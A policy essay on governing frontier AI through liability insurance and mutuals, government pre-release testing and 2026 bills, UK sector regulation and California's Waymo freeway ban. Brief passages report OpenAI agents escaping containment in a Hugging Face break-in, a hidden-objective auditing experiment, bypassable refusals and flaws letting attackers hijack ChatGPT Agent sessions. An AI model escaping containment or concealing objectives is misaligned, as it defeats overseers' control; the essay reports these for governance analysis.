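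Insurers can also influence public rules. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, model safety codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them, but governments almost always do, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces the codes and price coverage accordingly.

The most developed version for frontier AI is a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes that frontier companies form one. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. Its reviews would also provide expert investigation, whereas most court cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers. Dattani, Trout and Kvist all work at the Artificial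 Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) cites as precedent the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and spread fire-prevention practices.

Trout's longer article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains why a mutual might do better than an ordinary insurer. Most of the expertise is inside the AI companies, which could lend engineers to an insurer they owned. Members would also gain from research that reduced everyone's losses, whereas an ordinary insurer that paid for such research might see a competitor use the results to undercut it. Nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as effective private regulators involve mutuals.

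Developers probably won't form a mutual insurer without pressure. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some major insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies. His longer article proposes a law requiring the few frontier developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes. They could not use a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company, because it would have little reason to challenge its owner. If the developers failed to form a mutual, the government would force ordinary insurers to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

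Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the maximum payout, compared with typical premiums of 0.05–0.5% for cyber insurance. At 6–10%, an insurer would break even if it paid the full amount once every 10 to 17 years. Much of the premium presumably reflects uncertainty rather than a belief that disasters will be that frequent. Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million, which is why his proposal needs a mutual insurer or compulsion.

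### How premiums change the incentive

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion of damage to other people, so the expected damage is $200 million a year. A safety programme costing $60 million a year would halve the chance, preventing $100 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth buying from the public's point of view. Whether the developer buys it depends on who pays for the damage.

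| Arrangement | Developer's expected saving per year | Worth $60 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, and the developer can pay only $4 billion before going bankrupt | $40 million | No |
| Full insurance at a fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| Full insurance at a premium that follows the developer's own risk | $100 million | Yes |
| A mutual whose five members share all losses equally | $20 million | No |

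A developer insured at a fixed premium has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one, a problem known as moral hazard. A mutual whose five members split losses equally has a milder version of this problem, because a developer pays for its whole safety programme while the other members receive four-fifths of the saving. The mutual therefore has to charge careless members more, make them pay part of their own losses, or require precautions as a condition of cover.

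Sharing losses gives members a reason to watch one another. If one of the five let its risk double to 4%, the pool's expected losses would rise by $200 million a year, and each of the others would pay $40 million of that. Pooling also makes research easier to fund. If a $200 million project would save each member $100 million, no member would pay for it alone, but all five would gain by contributing $40 million each.

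The example may overstate the importance of bankruptcy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that the largest technology companies could pay a $20 billion judgment. It places more weight on overconfidence and the race for market share, and argues that a yearly premium makes a distant danger harder to ignore. But a $100 million premium may do little to slow a company that spends tens of billions on computing. The power to refuse cover could matter more, because if the law required insurance before a release, a refusal would block the release. In a mutual insurer, however, the company's competitors would help make that decision.

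Insurance also covers only harms for which courts would make a developer pay. If certification protected developers from lawsuits, premiums could fall without any improvement in safety. Under ordinary negligence rules, courts often judge a company by what its industry normally does, so an insurer that covered every frontier developer could limit claims by keeping that norm low. Trout recommends making developers liable for the damage whether or not they were careless, which would remove this incentive.

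### Losses larger than any insurer can pay

Trout puts the ceiling for commercial insurance at about $20 billion for one company. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer can lose no more than $20 billion, so it expects to pay only $20 million a year, or 2% of the expected damage. A precaution that halved the chance would be worth $500 million a year to the public but would reduce the premium by only about $10 million. Weil accepts that for such extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

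Frontier AI is particularly hard for a mutual to insure because insurance works best with many policyholders whose accidents are independent, and the industry has only a handful of developers, which use similar methods and could share the same flaw. After a disaster, the mutual might also have to ask its members for more money just when investors were abandoning the whole industry.

Other arrangements could raise the ceiling. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Benjamin Gil Friedman argues in Lawfare for making frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot pay for. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes government backstops as another option. The federal terrorism insurance programme, for example, shares extreme losses with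 insurers and caps total payouts at $100 billion a year. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, 800 times Trout's ceiling. No payment scheme would help if a catastrophe stopped the courts from working.

Weil replies that the precautions against small and large disasters overlap. Better security against theft and stronger containment of AI agents reduce the risk of both, and the Hugging Face break-in involved failures of this kind. His reply is fairly convincing for dangers that cause smaller accidents first, but weaker for an ability that appears in a new model and causes no insured losses until someone uses it to kill many people.

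### Setting a price without past losses

Insurers have priced rare disasters before. A 1981 study used nuclear insurance premiums to infer that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once every 400 years of operation. The leading government report had estimated once every 20,000 years of operation. According to Trout's article, a later study of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Premiums usually include a margin for uncertainty, which may partly explain this, but the official estimate of the risk was still far too low.

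Insurers do much worse with dangers they haven't thought of. Before September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks then cost them $32.5 billion, and many withdrew the cover or raised prices sharply. The federal government has since required insurers to price hypothetical attacks. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) calls for it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would make insurers consider particular disasters in advance and show how far their estimates differ, though not which estimate was right.

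For individual companies, Weil suggests basing premiums on computing power, test results and how widely a developer releases its models, with a surcharge for models that are hard to evaluate. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish weights would trigger a fresh assessment. An insurer that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones could still charge more for riskier activities, but this would give careless developers little reason to improve.

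### What the licensing agency must know

A licensing agency needs enough expertise to turn an aim such as "high confidence" into something it can check. It also has to recognise a verifier's bad tests even if the verifier's clients have had no accidents. It could give every verifier a model with a known hidden fault and see which ones find it, much as regulators of medical laboratories send out samples whose contents they already know. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. The agency would therefore also have to know how much access verifiers need, and require developers to provide it.

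Weil thinks a government could oversee insurers without any AI expertise, because it would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers can pay claims. This seems too optimistic. Checking whether an insurer has enough capital requires estimating how much it could lose at once, and for a mutual that depends on how likely its members' models are to fail together. Weil himself wants continued public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect.

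His sharpest criticism of licensed verifiers is that a government able to supervise them properly would need them much less. The best reply is that supervising verifiers takes fewer people than doing their work. If private verifiers examined 20 models a year, an agency could repeat the work on four of them, chosen without warning, with perhaps a fifth of the staff. Those staff would have to be as skilled as the verifiers', and the agency would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. In California, the Government Operations Agency is responsible for supervising verifiers.

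## Government testing and approval before release

Verifiers and insurers need a government to license them or to make developers use them. A public agency could also test each frontier model itself, or use someone else's tests to decide whether the developer may release it. No American statute requires developers to get government permission before release. During 2026, however, the federal government went from testing models by agreement to holding some of them back, and by December members of Congress had written three bills that would create a statutory power to block models.

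### The case for a public authority

In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell compared controlling dangers through safety rules set in advance with letting victims sue afterwards. He argued that rules work better when whoever causes the harm could not pay for all of it or would probably escape a lawsuit, and that lawsuits work better when companies understand the danger much better than regulators do. Lawsuits also cost less to administer, because courts only deal with accidents that happen.

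A frontier developer might well be unable to pay for the harm its model causes, or might never be sued for it. A large enough disaster would cost far more than insurers could cover, and the victims of a weapon built with a model's help might never learn that anyone had used the model. But developers know far more than regulators about their own systems, so the case for government testing depends heavily on whether the state can acquire enough expertise.

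The state already knows more than companies about some dangers. A tester has to know how nuclear weapons work to judge whether a model's advice on them would work, and much of that knowledge is classified. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, helped Anthropic build a classifier that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. The agency supplied warning signs that the company could use without seeing the classified information behind them. Intelligence agencies also know more than most companies about how foreign states break into American networks.

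A government can also bind companies that would rather not take part. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, chose not to sign the White House accord. In September, Senator Schiff (2026) welcomed the largest companies' calls for regulation, and argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that only legislation could require independent monitors at every company. A careful developer also loses less ground by waiting for a review if all developers have to wait for the same one.

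### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, works through voluntary agreements and cannot compel developers to take part. On 5 May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that they provide for evaluations before deployment and joint research. The agreements also cover testing after release, and developers may hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

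Tests are more informative when they include a version of the model without safeguards. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, and someone who bypasses the refusals or steals the weights can use that ability. Testers can measure the ability directly in the version without safeguards, then test the public version to see how much protection the safeguards add.

OpenAI and Anthropic have had government testing agreements since August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. An election can therefore change what the government tests for without a vote in Congress. In 2024 Senator Maria Cantwell, a senior Democrat on technology policy, proposed a legal basis for CAISI's predecessor in the Future of AI Innovation Act,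 but Congress did not pass it. The unit's standards would have been voluntary even under that bill.

### The order of 2 June

The administration had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

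1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, on the basis of a classified benchmark of cyber abilities.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it.
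4. The developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who get it next, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so a developer that follows every step could take considerably longer to reach the public. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so it would miss a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking, though CAISI might still test that model under its own agreements. The order sets no pass mark. Designation leads to access and consultation, but the order does not describe what happens if the government dislikes what it finds.

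The order says that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Lawyers at Skadden still advised developers to plan for a possible 30-day delay. Companies that do not take part face no penalty, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that non-participants could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

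The disclaimer only prevents officials from using this part of the order as the basis for a licensing scheme. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Models held back in the summer

On 12 June the department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Six days later, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked for the legal authority, technical evaluations and review process behind the decision, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). They also asked what standard of evidence the department had used and whether it would use the same one again. A copy of their statement archived by Capitol Releases gives 26 June as the deadline for a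 reply.

An export control can stop a release inside the United States because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export, even if both people are in California. If a chatbot is open to anyone who signs up, its developer cannot easily tell which users are foreign nationals, and so may have to withdraw it from everyone. It is less clear whether using a hosted model counts as receiving controlled technology. In 2009 guidance, the Commerce Department said that letting customers use computing power remotely was not in itself an export.

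OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 with open access, and showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. In a statement reproduced by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the company said that at the government's request it would start with a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government about their participation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company was working towards general availability as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

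| | Anthropic: Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Imposed export controls | Asked for a limited preview |
| Legal basis | Export-control powers; members of Congress asked which ones | None needed for a request |
| How it ended | A negotiated release after two and a half weeks | Clearance for a broad launch on 8 July |

Developers of the most capable models had good reason in the summer of 2026 to treat government approval as necessary for release, whatever the terms of the June order, because an administration that can impose export controls overnight has considerable power when it makes a request. The Center for American Progress concludes that the July clearance formalised government approval for the public release of frontier models. That goes a little too far, because no published rule specifies which models need clearance, who grants it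 or how a developer can appeal.

In August, Congress was still trying to find out how the system worked. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Gillibrand, asks which agencies and officials decide on a model's release, export and continued use, and names seven bodies that might be involved. It also asks whether the administration intends to use export controls against foreign nationals inside the country.

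### Three bills in Congress

In 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring the Energy Department to test the most powerful models before their developers could sell them (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Congress has moved slowly on AI legislation, with eleven bills clearing committee in the summer of 2026 but none reaching the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). President Trump still opposed regulation that month, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

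Even so, the proposals became stronger over the autumn. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
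| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| When | Before internal or external deployment | Before release | Continuously, in the July version, with reports at least twice a year |
| Who can block a release | The Commerce Secretary | The licensing authority, by withholding approval | The federal government; in the July version, a court at an attorney general's request |
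| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Release requires approval | No |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Stage reached | Discussion draft, 2 December | Introduced 3 December | Summary of the new version, 19 November |
| Start date | Emergency orders almost at once; most other duties after 18 months | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The SAFE AI Act would apply earliest, requiring tests before a company's own staff can use a model. Even that might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI's agents got out during training and security tests. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under the draft, CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated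 AI research.

Under a licensing scheme like the MONITOR Act, the developer has to persuade the authority to approve a model before releasing it. If the government instead has the power to halt releases, it has to notice the danger and act in time. Licensing is safer if the agency is competent and well staffed, but otherwise it delays harmless models.

The treatment of state laws has changed most. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws for three years. The July bill still overrode state safeguards, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft in September combined a similar override with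 a power to block unsafe models. None of the three later bills overrides stronger state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, its Republican sponsor, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

That change may have lost the FRONTIER Act some support. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised one, though Trahan says they are still talking. Any bill this Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027. If a new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027, most of the Act's duties would not begin until December 2028.

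Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today.

### Whether the government has the skill

How well any of these powers works depends on the people using it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that one proposed release gate would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave a new under secretary many tasks, including licensing verifiers, writing minimum requirements for safety frameworks and revising the law's thresholds. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill did little to set up the office that would do this work.

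The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues against simply paying CAISI to run the tests, because the tests do not exist yet. Their absence is a good reason to let several organisations develop them, but a weaker reason to keep the government from running them, since an agency can use tests that others invent.

The workload looks manageable. If five developers each submitted six models a year and every review took 30 days, the agency would have an average of about 2.5 reviews under way at a time. With ten testers on each, it would need about 25 people. Adding major updates and internal versions might triple that to 75, about twice the size of the European unit that evaluates models. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building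 a private industry of assessors from scratch.

Governments find it harder to recruit testers, because AI companies pay far more than the civil service. Still, government testers have found serious faults. In 2025, OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which an attacker could have combined with other techniques to take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. However, OpenAI cooperated fully with CAISI, and companies may give less help to a tester that has the power to block their products.

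Evaluators stationed inside a company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would learn things that outside evaluators would miss. They might also come to identify with the people they work beside. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at any one nuclear power plant.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying a useful model withholds its benefits, including some that improve safety. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them, so holding it back can leave hospitals and banks exposed for longer. The June order addresses this by giving trusted partners early access. The government could also shorten the delay by testing a model while the developer finishes its own checks.

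Whether a review justifies the delay it causes depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a 30-day delay costs the public $500 million in lost benefits. If the review has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a $1 trillion disaster, its expected benefit is $1 billion, so the delay is worthwhile. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, the expected benefit falls to $200 million, which is less than the delay costs. This favours a quick screening test for every model and a long review only for those that show a large jump in dangerous abilities.

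Delaying a model's public release also does not stop the company from using it for its own research while it waits for permission. A slow regulator could therefore widen the gap between what AI companies have and what everyone else knows about.

### Secret tests

If a benchmark of cyber abilities were published, its questions would help attackers, and developers could train their models on them. But classifying it makes it hard for a developer to predict whether its next model will be covered, or to argue that the NSA has made a mistake. Levi and colleagues advise companies to consider which staff will need security clearances, a requirement that is easier for Google to meet than for a start-up with many foreign engineers.

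Outsiders cannot check whether the NSA treats rival companies alike. The June order only requires officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The agency could publish the kinds of ability it measures, how many models it has assessed and how many it has designated, while keeping its test questions secret. Congressional committees with clearance could review individual cases.

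### Political misuse

A government with the power to stop a release could use it against a company it dislikes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why this is a practical concern. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation affects government purchasing but does not prevent a developer from releasing a model to the public.

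The courts have disagreed about it. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

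Both rulings can stand because the two courts considered different laws. The appeals court's reasoning is more worrying for other developers. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, but every company that hosts its own model has that ability. Developers also need it to repair or withdraw a model after a staged release.

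The effect may have spread beyond Anthropic. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had noticed the government's treatment of Anthropic when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6. This is an inference about OpenAI's motives, though a plausible one.

Supporters of legislation can reply that the government already has these powers and uses them without published criteria. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, so a developer has fewer ways to challenge them than it would under an ordinary licensing law. A statute could require written reasons, a deadline and a quick appeal. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process, but their draft gives the power to order a halt to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee whose department imposed the controls in June.

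The July version of the FRONTIER Act offered more protection. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block the release, but would have had to persuade a judge. This need not have been slow, because courts can issue temporary orders within a day or so in an emergency. The judge would still have depended on technical evidence from the verifier and the developer, and attorneys general can have political motives too.

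## Regulation by the authorities of each sector

Supporters of sector regulation would leave AI to the authorities that already oversee medicines, roads, banks and workplaces. The rules would apply to each particular use of a system. An agency that approves a whole model has to judge it without knowing what people will use it for.

How much a language model's mistake matters depends on how the model is used, since the same model can give a wrong answer about a shirt size or a drug dose. A medicines authority knows which errors injure patients, receives reports when devices fail, and can already order a product off the market. A new AI agency would need a statute to get comparable powers, and would then have to build medical expertise. Sector rules can also apply equally to decisions made by people and machines. A bank that refuses loans to women because of their sex breaks the same law whether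 a clerk or an algorithm made the decision. Sector regulation also doesn't require a definition of a frontier model, which legislators have struggled to write using computing thresholds.

These are good arguments for regulating uses, but they don't show that doing so is enough. Some dangers don't belong to any one sector, and the companies that supply the models may be outside every sector regulator's authority.

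### The British approach

The United Kingdom has set out this view most fully. A government white paper of March 2023 proposed that existing authorities apply five principles within their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. It proposed no AI statute or AI regulator. The government argued that a chatbot handling customer requests for a clothing shop should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps diagnose patients. A central government team would watch for risks that crossed sectors. Ministers considered giving regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles, but decided to try the approach without one first.

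In February 2024 the UK government asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI and offered them a total of £10 million to build their skills. It had already put an initial £100 million into the central team that became the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models by agreement with developers and cannot block a release. Ministers apparently never expected sector regulators to understand these models on their own.

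Regulators can sometimes use their existing powers to oversee AI, but a sector-led approach may still need new legislation, sector by sector. In January 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people. Ofcom did not need an AI law because the Online Safety Act already covered illegal content on the platform. The Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Parliament did have to pass a new law for driverless cars, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, because so much road law assumes that a human is driving.

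The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models but has yet to introduce a dedicated bill. In September 2026 a government spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). The next month the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

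Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that by December the government wanted to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree common safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law. Some members of Parliament want stronger domestic oversight sooner. On 6 December EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reported that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had rejected compulsory outside testing before a model's public release. His position is compatible with the October clause if ministers want to inspect a model when something worries them, without testing every model in advance.

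In its 2023 white paper, the government argued that sector regulators were the best judges of risk. Reynolds argued instead that Britain depends on the most advanced American systems and should avoid measures that make them harder to get. This could be a sensible reason for caution in a country that builds few frontier models, but it doesn't depend on how much British sector regulators know about AI.

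### Permits for driverless cars in California

California's regulation of driverless cars shows in much more detail how a sector regulator can allow a technology in stages. In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates the vehicle and the states license the driver, so both can claim authority over a driverless car. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports and oversees recalls but does not approve new cars before they go on sale. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the operator may carry passengers and charge them.

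California's DMV rewrote its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies for commercial deployment. Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicle and operations are safe. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis did not change.

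For pilot rides, the CPUC (2022) requires the matching DMV testing permit and forbids fares. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* adds that a company needs a DMV deployment permit before it can join the programmes that allow fares. The usual route to a paid driverless service looks like this:

| Stage | What the DMV grants | What the CPUC can then allow |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver in the car | A testing permit | Free pilot rides |
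| Nobody at the wheel | A driverless testing permit, after 50,000 miles with a safety driver | Free pilot rides, with a passenger safety plan |
| Commercial service | A deployment permit, after 50,000 driverless miles | Paid rides, with a passenger safety plan |

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, went through an earlier version of these steps. It got its driverless testing permit in October 2018 and permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023, almost five years later.

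A permit covers only the operational design domain, the conditions in which the company has shown that its cars can drive. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) sets out the areas and types of road that the DMV has approved. The company has to apply again to go beyond them. In November 2025 the DMV approved a larger area that included San Diego and Sacramento. Two months later, Waymo asked the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan for that area (*Advice Letter 0004*, 2026), and the CPUC (2026) did so on 14 August. The CPUC's approval came almost nine months after the DMV's, which is a long time in AI development.

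When Waymo began driverless freeway rides on 12 November 2025, it added a step of its own by offering them first to riders who had opted in to new features, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025).

### How Waymo lost access to the freeways

Waymo's cars began having trouble with roadworks the following spring. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo told the federal regulator, NHTSA, of six events in April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

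Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving the next day. On 8 June the company decided to recall the driving software in 3,871 cars, and on 25 June it began to return to freeways with a new version. Waymo owns the whole fleet and updates the software itself, so nobody had to take a car to a garage.

The fix did not work well enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In early November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Separately, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved in front of it. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, a video of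 the encounter circulated widely.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) says that the cars repeatedly entered construction zones, which posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", and continued to do so despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. The ban covers both the deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It lasts until Waymo satisfies the DMV that it has corrected the problem. In May, by contrast, Waymo's own committee imposed the restriction, according to the recall report.

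The DMV has authority only within its state, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas. City rides continued. Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so its freeway driving has in effect returned to the first stage in the table.

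Waymo filed two federal recalls on 19 November, both apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. The recall over closed freeway lanes still had no lasting remedy at the end of the month, and Waymo is keeping its driverless cars off freeways for now. The other recall, which concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand, followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the software update for this second recall by 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

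NHTSA is also investigating whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update. Together with the freeway incidents, this suggests that regulators should ask, as the DMV is now doing, for evidence that a software fix works on the road before they lift a restriction.

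### A good crash record and a real hazard

Waymo's overall record is very good. Over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%, or roughly three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that NHTSA requires, and other researchers can download the data and repeat the work. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, published by the insurer-funded safety institute IIHS, reached a similar general conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles.

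These figures don't show that the DMV was wrong. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the kind of driving the department banned. The entries into closed lanes also caused no collisions or injuries, so a comparison of injury crashes would omit them. A car moving at speed among road workers might do no harm ten times and kill several people the next. The DMV treated the near misses as evidence of danger, which is probably the right approach to a rare and severe hazard. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, takes a much less cautious approach to near misses.

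### What made a partial ban possible

The DMV could act against only Waymo's freeway driving because it had approved the company's service for specific areas and kinds of road. The April rules also let it limit the size of a company's fleet and the places, speeds and weather in which its cars may drive.

The DMV took a blunter approach in an earlier case. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian about six metres after another car had knocked her into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits entirely, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise never restarted its driverless service, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding it in December 2024. A full suspension can be right when a regulator no longer trusts the operator, but it would have been excessive for Waymo, whose cars were driving well in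 cities.

Incident reports also mattered. Waymo's recall filing gave dates, numbers of cars and a description of the June remedy, so anyone could see that the November incidents repeated the same failure. The April rules require companies to report more warning signs of a crash, including system failures and hard braking. They also let police issue a notice to a company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The DMV did not have to rely entirely on Waymo for evidence, because many people can witness three cars entering a construction site.

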